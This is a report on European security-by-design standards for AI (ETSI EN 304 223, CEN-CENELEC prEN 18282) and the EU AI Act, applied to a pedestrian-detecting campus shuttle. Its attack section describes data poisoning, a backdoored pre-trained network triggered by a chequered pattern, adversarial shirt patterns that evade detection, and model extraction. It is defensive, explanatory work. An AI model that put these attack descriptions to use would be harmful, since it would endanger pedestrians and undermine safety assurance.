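# European security-by-design standards for AI systems and their relation to the assurance of autonomous ground vehicles

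## European standards bodies, the AI Act and attacks on AI systems

Security by design means treating security as a requirement from a product's first design decision until its disposal, instead of adding protection to a finished product. European standards bodies are now turning this approach into written requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their two main texts are EN 304 223, a general baseline from ETSI, and prEN 18282, a draft from CEN and CENELEC in support of the European Union's AI Act.

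Autonomous ground vehicles are land vehicles that drive themselves for some or all of their task. They include road cars, delivery robots and factory trucks that move pallets. Their makers have to justify the claim that a particular vehicle is safe enough to use among people, and they have their own methods for doing so. AI security affects vehicle safety because these vehicles often use AI to detect what is around them, and someone who tampers with the AI may be able to make a vehicle miss a pedestrian.

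### The three bodies and what they publish

EU law recognises three organisations as writers of European Standards. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, covers most products and services. CENELEC covers electrical engineering, and ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, covers telecommunications and much other digital technology. None of them is an EU institution. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye. Engineers who want to help write a CEN standard apply through their national body. ETSI admits companies, research institutes and public administrations directly, although national bodies vote on its European Standards. In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21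 (JTC 21) for AI, and one of its working groups deals with cybersecurity.

The letters "EN" before a number mark a European Standard, and "prEN" marks a draft of one. Once a European Standard is adopted, each CEN and CENELEC member must make it a national standard without altering it, according to the cover page of prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Similarly, ETSI adopted EN 304 223, its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the text and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

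A technical specification also contains requirements, but ETSI can publish one faster because the committee that wrote it may approve it without a vote by national bodies. A technical report contains explanation and examples but no requirements. EN 304 223 is accompanied by the technical specification TS 104 216, which covers how to assess whether a system conforms to the standard, and the technical report TR 104 128, a guide with examples of implementation. Each numbered statement in a standard is called a provision. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and ETSI's drafting rules forbid the word "must" except in direct citation.

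National standards bodies must adopt a European Standard, but a manufacturer may ignore it unless a contract or a law requires its use.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal effect

Since 1985 the EU has written much of its product law in two layers. Legislation contains only "essential requirements", and standards supply the technical detail, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. A harmonised standard is a European Standard that the Commission has requested for this purpose. One standard, EN 18286, has already completed the harmonisation process for the AI Act. It covers the quality management systems that companies need if they provide high-risk AI systems, the category to which the Act's main technical requirements apply.

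The European Commission started the process in 2023, before the AI Act was law, by sending a formal request for AI standards. In 2025 it replaced the request with a version fitted to the final Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards lists ten subjects, including cybersecurity, risk management, data quality, human oversight and robustness. The request went to CEN and CENELEC, not to ETSI, so EN 304 223 is not part of this process.

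Experts in JTC 21 then write the draft. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers. They comment but do not vote or help with the drafting. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft standard for the AI Act that existed at the time. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with how the standards fitted together.

The next step is the public enquiry, in which national bodies collect comments and vote on the draft. Adam Leon Smith wrote in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the enquiry for prEN 18286 ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and that 17 partner and liaison organisations, including trade unions and consumer groups, could also comment.

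A formal vote on the final text normally follows. In October 2025, however, CEN and CENELEC decided that AI standards could skip this vote after a positive enquiry, a measure they called exceptional and temporary. JTC 21 would then deal with the enquiry comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A text can therefore become a European Standard before objections to it have been answered. EN 18286 seems to have gone through a formal vote anyway, since the catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 11 June 2026 as the closing date for one. The standard was published that summer, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it at the end of July as the first standard in support of the Act.

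A standard published by CEN and CENELEC has no legal effect until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Before doing so, the Commission checks the standard against the legislation, using a checklist agreed with the two bodies. Among other things, tests must be reproducible by others, and requirements must concern the product's design and properties, not the manufacturer's competence or resources. The Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the standard became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in a database of digital regulation.

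Citation creates the presumption of conformity. A company that follows the cited standard counts as meeting the legal requirements behind it, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. Article 40 of the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, limits the presumption "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". Citation of a quality management standard therefore creates no presumption that a company meets its cybersecurity duties. A company may also show compliance by other means, but then it has no presumption of conformity. The European Parliament or a member state can object that a cited standard falls short of the law, and the Commission may then keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

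This arrangement lets private organisations write text with legal force. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the AI standards work and that the public cannot find out which employers the experts represent. The Commission replied that, according to a questionnaire within JTC 21, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It also admitted that it holds no official statistics and that the membership list shows only which national body appointed each person, so outsiders cannot easily check either account. Both sides rely on the Court of Justice's ruling in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), which treats harmonised standards as part of EU law. The Commission argues that this status, and the public access that comes with it, begins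 when a standard is cited and does not extend to drafts or minutes. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that the standards bodies work more openly (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What Article 15(5) requires, and from when

Article 15 of the AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems. Its fifth paragraph, reproduced on the European Commission's AI Act help desk page *Article 15*, sets three cybersecurity requirements. High-risk systems must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where a system has vulnerabilities specific to AI, the solutions must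 include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

A provider who only tries to keep attackers out has addressed just the first of the listed measures. Suppose someone adds false images to the training data of a pedestrian detector. Checking where images come from is prevention. Noticing that the detector has become worse at recognising people in one kind of clothing is detection, and taking the affected version out of service is a response. Retraining on clean data resolves the problem. A speed limit that leaves the vehicle time to stop even when the detector is late would be a control, since it contains the damage from a successful attack.

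Article 15's paragraph on robustness concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies. A camera lens covered in mud is a robustness problem, while a sticker designed to confuse the camera is a cybersecurity problem, even if the vehicle makes the same mistake. The article requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, and requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. For cybersecurity, it specifies no measure and no level beyond "appropriate", which leaves much of the practical meaning of that word to a standard. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, observed that earlier legal work had paid little attention to the robustness and cybersecurity requirements, and identified legal challenges and shortcomings in the provisions on both.

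The obligation does not apply yet. Under the original Act, the rules for most high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026, and the rules for AI in products already covered by their own EU legislation were to start on 2 August 2027. In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council postponed both dates through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The legislators' stated reasons included delays in producing standards and appointing national authorities.

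The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 15, but it made two other changes that affect cybersecurity. A new paragraph in Article 42 brings into the Act a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. A high-risk AI system that falls under that law and satisfies the conditions in its Article 12 now also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, so following a harmonised AI standard is not the only way to meet them. The legislators also clarified the exemption for older systems. If a provider has sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the new requirements start to apply, it can keep selling units of that type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly.

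The Act leaves road vehicles to their own sector's legislation, to which lawmakers are to add requirements corresponding to Article 15 later. Vehicles are nevertheless exposed to the same kinds of attack as other AI systems, and they are a convenient example of how those attacks differ from one another.

### The attacks, in a vehicle that looks for pedestrians

A small driverless shuttle on a hospital campus might use a camera and a machine-learning model to detect pedestrians, and brake when somebody is in its path. Its developers would train the model on a large collection of street pictures in which people had marked the pedestrians by hand, instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Most of the attacks on AI systems exploit some aspect of building software this way.

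In **data poisoning**, an attacker manipulates the data a model learns from. Someone with access to the training images could add a few hundred photographs of people in orange jackets, with the people labelled as background. The trained model would detect most pedestrians normally but would tend to overlook those in orange jackets. An ordinary test might well miss the fault, because overall accuracy would hardly change. The definition in prEN 18282 also covers poisoned data that a system looks up while it runs.

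**Model poisoning** reaches the vehicle through a pre-trained component. Developers usually adapt an image network that somebody else has trained on general pictures rather than train their own. An attacker who alters that network before the shuttle's developers download it could plant a hidden response that stops it detecting any person near a certain chequered pattern. Checking the developers' own training data would not reveal the tampering, and further training on clean pictures may fail to remove it.

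In **model evasion**, the attacker manipulates the input to a trained model rather than its training. The crafted input is called an adversarial example. For instance, a printed pattern on a shirt might look merely odd to a person but change the model's calculation just enough that it no longer identifies the wearer as a pedestrian. CEN and CENELEC's draft defines an adversarial example by its "small perturbation" compared with a normal input, but its definition of model evasion has no such limit. Walking behind a large painted board to fool the camera would therefore seem to count as model evasion but not as the use of an adversarial example.

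A **confidentiality attack** extracts information and need not change the shuttle's behaviour. Somebody who buys a used shuttle could copy its model by showing the camera many thousands of images, recording which people it marks, and training a new model on the results (model extraction). An attacker can also target the training data, by trying to determine whether it included a particular photograph (membership inference) or to reconstruct what its pictures contained (model inversion). Stealing a vehicle's model also creates a safety risk, because an attacker with a good copy can test evasion patterns in private until one works.

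**Model flaws** fit the list least well, since a flaw is a condition of the model rather than something an attacker does. Article 15(5) does not define the term. The introduction to prEN 18282 refers to the "exploitation of model flaws", which suggests that the most sensible reading is a weakness present from the start that an attacker finds and uses. If the training images contained hardly any people sitting on the ground, the shuttle may fail to detect them. Nobody planted that gap, and an attacker who discovers it needs no special pattern to use it. They could sit down in the road, or ask someone else to, in order to cause a collision. The same gap endangers a patient who has fallen over, and when no attacker is involved it looks much more like a question of robustness or ordinary safety.

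The European standards bodies do not yet use the same terms for attacks on AI systems. ETSI's standard treats data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack, whereas CEN and CENELEC separate poisoning from adversarial examples, as Article 15(5) does. All three bodies distinguish protection against these attacks from what the CEN-CENELEC draft calls conventional cybersecurity, meaning protection that is not specific to AI, such as passwords, access rights and software patches. A thief who copies the shuttle's model from a badly protected server has made a conventional attack on an AI asset, which defences against adversarial examples would not prevent.

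### Security by design, assurance and conformity assessment

Security by design is one of three activities that often come up in discussions of these attacks, and they are easily confused because the same test report may be used in all three. It concerns how developers build and maintain a system. ETSI groups its requirements into five phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. A shuttle operator who wipes the model from a scrapped vehicle is therefore practising security by design, as are the shuttle's developers when they decide, before collecting any images, who may add to the collection and how they will trace each image to its source.

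Assurance means giving other people good grounds for confidence in the result. In safety engineering, this usually takes the form of an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system has a stated property in a stated environment. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. For the shuttle, the claim might be that it will stop for pedestrians on this campus when travelling at no more than 15 kilometres an hour, even if someone has tried to deceive its camera. The developers would then have to present tests of patterned clothing, records of where the pictures came from and braking measurements, and explain why these together support the claim. A critic can challenge the evidence or the reasoning that connects it to the claim.

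Conformity assessment determines whether a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. The AI Act defines the term more narrowly, as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system has fulfilled the Act's requirements for such systems. The Spanish AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), quotes this definition in its guide for companies. The provider is responsible for the assessment and, depending on the type of system, either carries it out itself or brings in a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to do such assessments.

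Security by design, conformity assessment and a safety case can lead to different results for the same vehicle. A shuttle could satisfy every requirement on a list even though nobody had argued that the list was adequate for a campus full of patients in wheelchairs. Its developers could also have a persuasive safety case and still fail the conformity assessment because they had left out a required document. A team may also follow security by design with great care but be unable to persuade anyone that it did so if it kept no records.

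## ETSI's common baseline for all deployed AI systems

EN 304 223 covers nearly every AI system intended for use. It has no risk threshold or list of sectors, so the same provisions apply to the hospital shuttle, a shop's chatbot and a bank's fraud detector. ETSI exempts only academics who create and test systems purely for research. The document is free to download and 16 pages long, with six pages of provisions.

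### The case for one baseline

ETSI's case for a common baseline begins with how AI differs from other software. The introduction to EN 304 223 lists data poisoning, indirect prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a language model will later read), differences in how organisations manage data, and "model obfuscation", which the standard does not define. A company with good conventional cybersecurity may have no procedure for any of them. Many of these risks also look similar across sectors. A bank and a shuttle maker that both download pre-trained models need to know where the models came from, and it would be wasteful for each sector to develop its own check.

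Supply chains are another reason for a common baseline. One firm may train a general model, a second adapt it and a third run the finished system. If each follows its own security rules, the last firm has to compare documents that have little in common. Hall, in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a post for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), expected organisations to cite the standard in supplier requirements and procurement, and to find it easier to produce evidence for audits. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) also lists lower compliance costs and greater interoperability as benefits, but gives no figures for either. ETSI has also mapped the requirements to the AI Act, to an AI cybersecurity profile from the US standards agency NIST and to Singapore's AI security guidelines, which should let a company that sells in several markets reuse some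 of its work.

In *ETSI Activities in Artificial Intelligence and Data*, Mueck (2026), who chairs ETSI's Board, argued that users of a conforming product can be sure its maker considered key design principles, and need not rely on a manufacturer's poorly documented methods. This is probably the most convincing part of the case, because it holds even if the baseline is too low. It is useful for a hospital to learn that its supplier keeps no inventory of its models, whether or not an inventory would make the shuttle safe.

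Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for the standard, said in a press release that the work behind it gives organisations grounds for "full confidence" in the security of AI systems (ETSI, 2026). According to provision 5.1.3-4 of the standard, however, "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems even after an organisation has applied controls.

### From British and American guidelines to a European Standard

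The text derives from guidelines for secure AI development that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its American counterpart, CISA, published in November 2023. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), which also published them, said they were mainly for providers that use models hosted by an organisation or accessed through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The guidelines were advice and set no requirements for companies to conform to.

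DSIT then drafted a code of practice and consulted on it between 15 May and 9 August 2024. According to the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), 80% of respondents endorsed the plan, and support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures show that interested organisations had few objections, but they are not evidence that the measures work. After the consultation, the government added a principle on the end of a system's life, bringing the total to 13. It also added two groups, data custodians and affected entities, and made the principles more specific to AI.

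The government published the Code on 31 January 2025. It was voluntary, but it already used "shall" and "should" as standards bodies do, because it was intended for submission to ETSI. ETSI (2025) published the result as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April. The text went through the approval procedure for European Standards from 8 September to 8 December 2025. According to ETSI, national bodies from more than 30 European countries gave feedback.

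All 72 provisions of the Code reappear almost word for word in the specification and the European Standard. The standard still attributes its "End-users" group to expectations in "the voluntary Code", without identifying that code. A cross-reference that ETSI added for open-source models points to the clause on infrastructure, which doesn't mention them, and the error remained after the approval procedure. These mistakes do little harm, but they suggest that the European consultation led to only light editing, perhaps because hundreds of organisations had already commented on the British documents.

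ETSI did make one substantial change, which was to remove the normative references, the documents a reader needs in order to apply the standard. The specification had 21 of these, including the international standard for information security management, ISO/IEC 27001, but also a beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a quick guide from Google and a software toolkit from Nvidia. It would have been odd for a European Standard to depend on documents that a single company can rewrite. EN 304 223 keeps all 21 as background reading.

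A company can therefore conform to the standard without consulting another document. But the standard includes no test methods, metrics or security levels from other sources, so when provision 5.2.2-1 requires "appropriate measures" to secure models and data, the company has to decide for itself what is appropriate.

The standard is also independent of any EU law. Its entry in the Estonian standards body's catalogue lists "None" under directives and regulations. By contrast, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a set of ETSI standards written for the Cyber Resilience Act. ETSI says EN 304 223 is positioned to support the cybersecurity provisions of the AI Act, but following it creates no presumption of conformity.

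### Five phases and 13 principles

The table shows which principles ETSI assigns to each of the five phases, and how many provisions under each principle contain only "shall", only "should", or both.

| Phase | Principle | "Shall" only | "Should" only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Awareness of threats | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Design | 2. Design for security | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Threats and risk management | 3 | 2 | 2 |
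| Design | 4. Human responsibility | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Development | 5. Assets | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Development | 6. Infrastructure | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Development | 7. Supply chain | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Documentation | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Development | 9. Testing and evaluation | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Deployment | 10. Communication with users | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Maintenance | 11. Updates and patches | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitoring | 1 | 3 | 0 |
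| End of life | 13. Disposal | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **45** | **23** | **4** |

Design and development account for 57 of the 72 provisions. Principle 1 requires organisations to include AI security in staff training, adapt it to each person's role, and teach developers secure coding for AI. Principle 3 requires developers and operators to analyse threats and to repeat the analysis whenever someone adds or changes a setting. Developers also have to manage the risk from functions that the system does not need. For example, a shuttle maker that uses only the image functions of a model built for images and text would have to consider what an attacker could do with the text functions. Principle 4 covers human oversight and recommends outputs that people can assess for themselves.

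In the development phase, Principle 5 requires an inventory of assets and the connections between them, version control, protection of sensitive data, and recovery plans that account for attacks on AI. Principle 6 covers the computers and networks around the model. Developers must keep separate environments for development and tuning. Anyone who offers outside access through an API must limit its abuse, for example by capping queries, which would slow an attacker trying to copy a model by collecting its answers. Both developers and operators need an incident plan and a published policy for receiving vulnerability reports.

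Principle 7 covers third-party components. An operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model must justify the choice in writing and have mitigating controls. Developers and operators must also re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. Principle 9 requires security testing before a developer releases a system and again before an operator deploys it.

After that, the standard goes into much less detail. Principle 10 requires operators to tell users how the system handles their data and what its limits are. Principle 11 requires developers to supply security updates where possible and to prepare for cases where no update is available. Principle 12 covers logs and changes in behaviour. Principle 13 requires secure disposal when an organisation retires a system or transfers a model or its training data to someone else.

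### Designing for security, provision by provision

Principle 2 is the part of the standard closest to the ordinary meaning of security by design. It has nine provisions. Under the first, 5.1.2-1, a developer or operator deciding whether to create an AI system has to write down the problem it wants to solve, the security risks AI would bring and how it would reduce those risks. For the shuttle, the developers would have to consider adversarial patterns while they could still choose a second type of sensor. Under provision 5.1.2-1.1, the people who control the data also take part in these discussions if they work for the developer.

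The central technical demand, in provision 5.1.2-2, is that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". This is hard to test because the provision does not specify any type of attack or level of resistance. It also covers failure, so a design team cannot satisfy it by considering only intruders.

Provision 5.1.2-3 requires an audit trail covering the operation and management of models, datasets and prompts (the inputs that direct a model's response). Provision 5.1.2-4 requires an AI-specific risk assessment for every external component. The shuttle's developers would need one for the image network they downloaded, though the provision does not specify what they should do if the network's maker will not answer their questions.

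Provision 5.1.2-5 requires data custodians to ensure that a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data. Pictures taken inside a hospital might be acceptable for training a vehicle that never leaves the campus, but not for training a model intended for worldwide sale, because a buyer might be able to reconstruct some of them. Provision 5.1.2-5.1 recommends encouraging employees to report security risks.

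Provision 5.1.2-6 limits what a successful attacker can reach. Developers and operators may give the AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and have to assess the risk of each. If the shuttle can read the hospital's appointment list to plan its route, it should not be able to change appointments.

Under 5.1.2-7, a company that works with an external provider "shall" carry out due diligence on it but only "should" ensure that it follows the standard. A shuttle maker can therefore conform even if the firm that trained its pedestrian detector does not. This weakens the argument from supply chains, since only the company that claims to follow the baseline has to do so. A stricter rule would have been hard to apply because many developers build on free models from people they have no contract with.

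### Documenting data, models and prompts

The six provisions of Principle 8 apply to developers and matter most after something has gone wrong. Provision 5.2.4-1 requires developers to document the system's design and their plans for maintaining it. Making the documents available to operators and data custodians is a recommendation, not a requirement. Provision 5.2.4-1.1 also recommends that the documents cover the sources of training data, the system's intended scope and limitations, guardrails (rules that restrict what the system may do), how long to retain data, how often to review the system, and potential failure modes.

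Provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes for any model components they make available to others. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. The shuttle's developers could compare the hash of the network they downloaded with the published one to check whether anyone had altered the file in transit. The comparison would not help if the network's maker had trained it on poisoned data, because the published hash would then match the poisoned version.

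Under provision 5.2.4-2, developers who train a model on data from public sources must record how they obtained the data, where it came from and how the model uses it. ETSI explains in the provision that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Provision 5.2.4-2.1 recommends that the record include at least the web address and the date and time of collection.

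A developer can meet the requirement in 5.2.4-2 without recording any dates, but a record of when it downloaded its training data can help after an attack. Suppose a security researcher reports that an attacker controlled a website of street photographs for two weeks in March. A developer that recorded only the website's name knows that the model may have been trained on poisoned pictures. If it also recorded the download date, it may be able to rule this out, or to find the affected pictures and retrain without them.

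Provision 5.2.4-3 recommends keeping a log of changes to system prompts, the standing instructions that guide a model's behaviour, and to other configuration that affects how the system works. A shuttle's pedestrian detector may have no prompts, but it will probably have a minimum confidence for classifying a shape as a person. An unrecorded change to that setting could be as dangerous as a poisoned dataset.

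### How duties pass from developer to operator to end-user

The standard divides its duties among five groups, and one organisation can belong to several. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy it within their own infrastructure or maintain it, and data custodians control the data's permissions and integrity. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system. In the shuttle example, the hospital would be the operator, and a porter who calls the vehicle from a phone would be an end-user.

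ETSI defines the fifth group, affected entities, as individuals and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. Taken literally, this excludes anyone the shuttle hits, though a pedestrian in its path ought to belong to the group. The phrase comes unchanged from the UK Code and may be a drafting error for "indirectly affected", but that would also describe a person in a collision poorly.

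Security information flows down this chain. When a developer finds a threat it cannot resolve, 5.1.3-2 requires it to inform the operator, who must add the threat to its own analysis and inform end-users. Under 5.4.1-1, patches also pass from developer to operator to end-users. Operators must also warn end-users before updating a model, explain security updates in an accessible way, and share their written reasons for using a poorly documented component.

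Operators have firmer obligations to end-users than developers have to operators. An operator "shall" describe the system's limitations and potential failure modes, but a developer only "should" list failure modes in its documentation and share its test findings. Provision 5.3.1-2 partly makes up for this by requiring an external developer to provide "all necessary information" for the operator's guidance to users. The two could easily disagree about what is necessary, so a hospital would do well to define it in the purchase contract, where it can specifically request the test reports.

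Provision 5.2.1-4, on protecting sensitive data against unauthorised access, is the only one that binds end-users. Affected entities have no duties, and the standard offers them little. Provision 5.3.1-3 recommends that developers and operators support them during and after a security incident, but the process is agreed in contracts with end-users, and most pedestrians have no contract with anyone involved.

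### Where the weaker verb matters

In ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the technical report that accompanies the standard, "should" means that organisations follow a recommendation unless it is inappropriate, for instance because of the type of model. But the guide contains no requirements, so a company that ignores a recommendation without a good reason has still met every "shall" requirement.

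The recommendations are concentrated in a few areas. Of the 15 provisions on human responsibility, testing and monitoring, 11 contain only "should", while the supply chain principle has no such provisions. On the whole, the standard requires inventories, plans, policies and records, but more often only recommends checking whether the defences work.

For example, a developer must test a system's security before releasing it, but 5.2.5-2.1 only recommends independent testers. One reason not to require them is that a small firm might struggle to pay for outside specialists. However, this means the shuttle's developers may test their own detector, and designers tend to test a defence against the attacks they had in mind when they designed it.

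Updates raise a similar problem, because provision 5.4.1-2 only recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security testing. Further training can change how a detector responds to images it used to handle well, so test results for the old version may not hold for the new one. An assessor might argue that an updated model is a newly released model, which 5.2.5-1 requires developers to test. The developer could reply that 5.4.1-2 would then be redundant. A company could therefore reasonably argue that it still conforms if it sends a retrained detector to every shuttle without new security tests.

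The baseline requires operators to log what the system and its users do ("shall") but only recommends that they analyse the logs ("should"). An operator that stores the logs and looks at them only after an accident therefore meets the requirement. Threat analysis is also mandatory, but the sentence in 5.1.3-1 that mentions data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference is a recommendation. Its examples do not include evasion, the attack that most obviously threatens a pedestrian.

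Some of the firm requirements also leave operators considerable discretion. Provision 5.1.3-1.3 requires operators to apply controls to the risks they have identified, based on considerations that include cost "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". Two hospitals running the same shuttle could identify the same weakness and make opposite decisions about paying for a second sensor, and both would conform.

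A baseline for every deployed system almost has to include a clause like this. A shop whose chatbot recommends shoes has no reason to spend as much on security as a vehicle operator, and the standard has no risk categories to separate the two. A company's risk tolerance is a reasonable guide when the company itself bears the loss, but a much worse one for a vehicle, because the people who might be run over have no say in how much risk the company accepts.

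### The guide, generative AI and the next version

The guide, TR 104 128, is more than four times as long as the standard. It has an entry for each of the 72 provisions, with examples of how different organisations might meet it. DSIT commissioned the original version from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect who co-leads a widely used list of the main risks in applications built on language models. According to the NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, DSIT, the NCSC and the UK's data protection regulator reviewed that version before it went to ETSI.

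The examples use imaginary organisations. Several build chatbots on someone else's language model: a large enterprise, a small shop, a hospital that gives general health advice, and a local council that handles planning applications. A technology company develops a new model for text, sound and images, and a mid-sized software firm further trains a freely available classification model to detect fraudulent payments. ETSI's magazine article also mentions a law firm that combines an open language model with confidential casework.

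None of these organisations operates a vehicle or other moving machine. The fraud detector is the most similar to the shuttle, since its makers also retrain another party's classifier and have to consider what problems they may have inherited. But a wrongly blocked payment can usually be reversed, and the fraud team may have hours to look at a suspicious case, while a shuttle has perhaps two seconds to respond.

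ETSI allows organisations to meet the provisions in ways other than the guide's examples. The guide can also help an assessor draw up test scenarios and a test plan. Its 151 references include NIST publications, TextAttack (a tool that generates adversarial examples for language software) and a Wikipedia article on managing APIs. The guide dates from May 2025 and refers throughout to the earlier specification, but this causes little trouble because the provisions kept their numbers.

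In January 2026 ETSI announced another technical report, TR 104 159, which will apply the principles to generative AI. It is planned to cover deepfakes, misinformation, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright, several of which go beyond protecting a system from attack. ETSI promised "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary, although technical reports contain no requirements. In July 2026 the committee's page, ETSI's *TC SAI*, listed a document on preventing harm from generative AI, which may be this report, but the page gives no number.

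The same page listed new work on computing platforms and incident reporting but no new version of EN 304 223, so a revision does not appear to be under way. On the web page that presents the British Code, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the UK government promises to update the Code to mirror ETSI's text. In mid-January 2026 techUK, the British technology trade association, said in its notice *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) that the update would come soon, but in May the government's page still listed no change since the original publication. The delay matters little to a British company that follows the Code, because the provisions are nearly identical, but the company may have to explain to a customer elsewhere in Europe why its documents cite a different text.

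## The CEN-CENELEC draft written for the AI Act

prEN 18282 is based on Article 15(5) of the AI Act, whereas ETSI organised its baseline around the phases of a system's life. The draft is meant to help providers of high-risk AI systems comply with that paragraph, and its scope repeats much of the wording almost word for word, listing the attacks in the same order. According to a German project page, Working Group 5 of JTC 21, which handles cybersecurity for AI systems, began the project in autumn 2024. The version released for comment in May 2026 is about 55 pages long, of which roughly 25 contain the requirements.

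Those 25 pages are not free to read, and the German edition of the CEN-CENELEC draft costs at least 149.80 euros. The free sample contains only the foreword, introduction, scope, table of contents and definitions as far as "integrity". The headings of clauses 5 to 12 show the method, but not what a provider has to do at each step or whether a given sentence uses "shall" or "should".

### One article and one kind of threat

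Like ETSI's case for a baseline, the argument for such a narrow document starts from what is unusual about AI. The introduction to the CEN-CENELEC draft lists attack surfaces specific to AI, complex data pipelines, learning mechanisms, and dependence on software, hardware and services. A strict password policy may keep strangers away from the shuttle's training images, but it will not reveal false labels in them.

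Good standards already exist for the password policy itself. If Working Group 5 had added its own rules on passwords and patches, a company that follows ISO/IEC 27001 would have two sets of rules for the same server and would have to resolve any differences between them. Other groups in JTC 21 are also writing standards on data quality, human oversight and risk management. A specialised text leaves those subjects to them and can cover poisoned data and adversarial examples in more detail.

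The link to a single article also has a legal advantage. A provider needs to know exactly which requirements the presumption of conformity covers, and this is much easier to establish when the whole document addresses one paragraph. Many of ETSI's 72 provisions, by contrast, have no direct counterpart in Article 15(5), such as those on staff training.

This approach is weak in that it depends on other documents. Working Group 5 intends the draft to be used alongside the other harmonised standards for the Act, but so far only the one on quality management exists. A provider that conformed only to prEN 18282 would not demonstrate anything about its conventional cybersecurity.

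A reader could easily miss that the May 2026 draft excludes conventional cybersecurity, because the exclusion appears only in the introduction. The scope refers to "ensuring the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems" without any such restriction. What appears to be an earlier description of the CEN-CENELEC project included the exclusion in the scope itself. Restoring it there would be sensible, since buyers often decide from the scope whether a standard meets their needs.

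### From circumstances to risks

Clause 5 contains the general framework, with headings on the relationship between threats, vulnerabilities and measures, the required outcomes, and documentation of the framework. The analysis begins in clause 6 with the "relevant circumstances", a phrase from Article 15(5). Here the provider examines the operational context, the assets that matter for security, and the conditions of operation and deployment. For the shuttle, the context would include patients on crutches and visitors who have never seen a driverless vehicle. The assets would include the training images, the detector and the minimum confidence for classifying a shape as a person. Annex D covers AI-specific assets and is the only normative annex, so it forms part of the requirements.

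The definitions don't fit this clause well. The draft defines "circumstances" as specific, short-term conditions and "environment" as structural and long-term factors, including the "asset landscape" that needs protection. By these definitions, a hospital open day is a circumstance, while the detector is part of the environment. Yet clause 6 places assets under circumstances. The AI Act doesn't define "circumstances", and the word's ordinary meaning includes both, so a broader definition would fit the law better.

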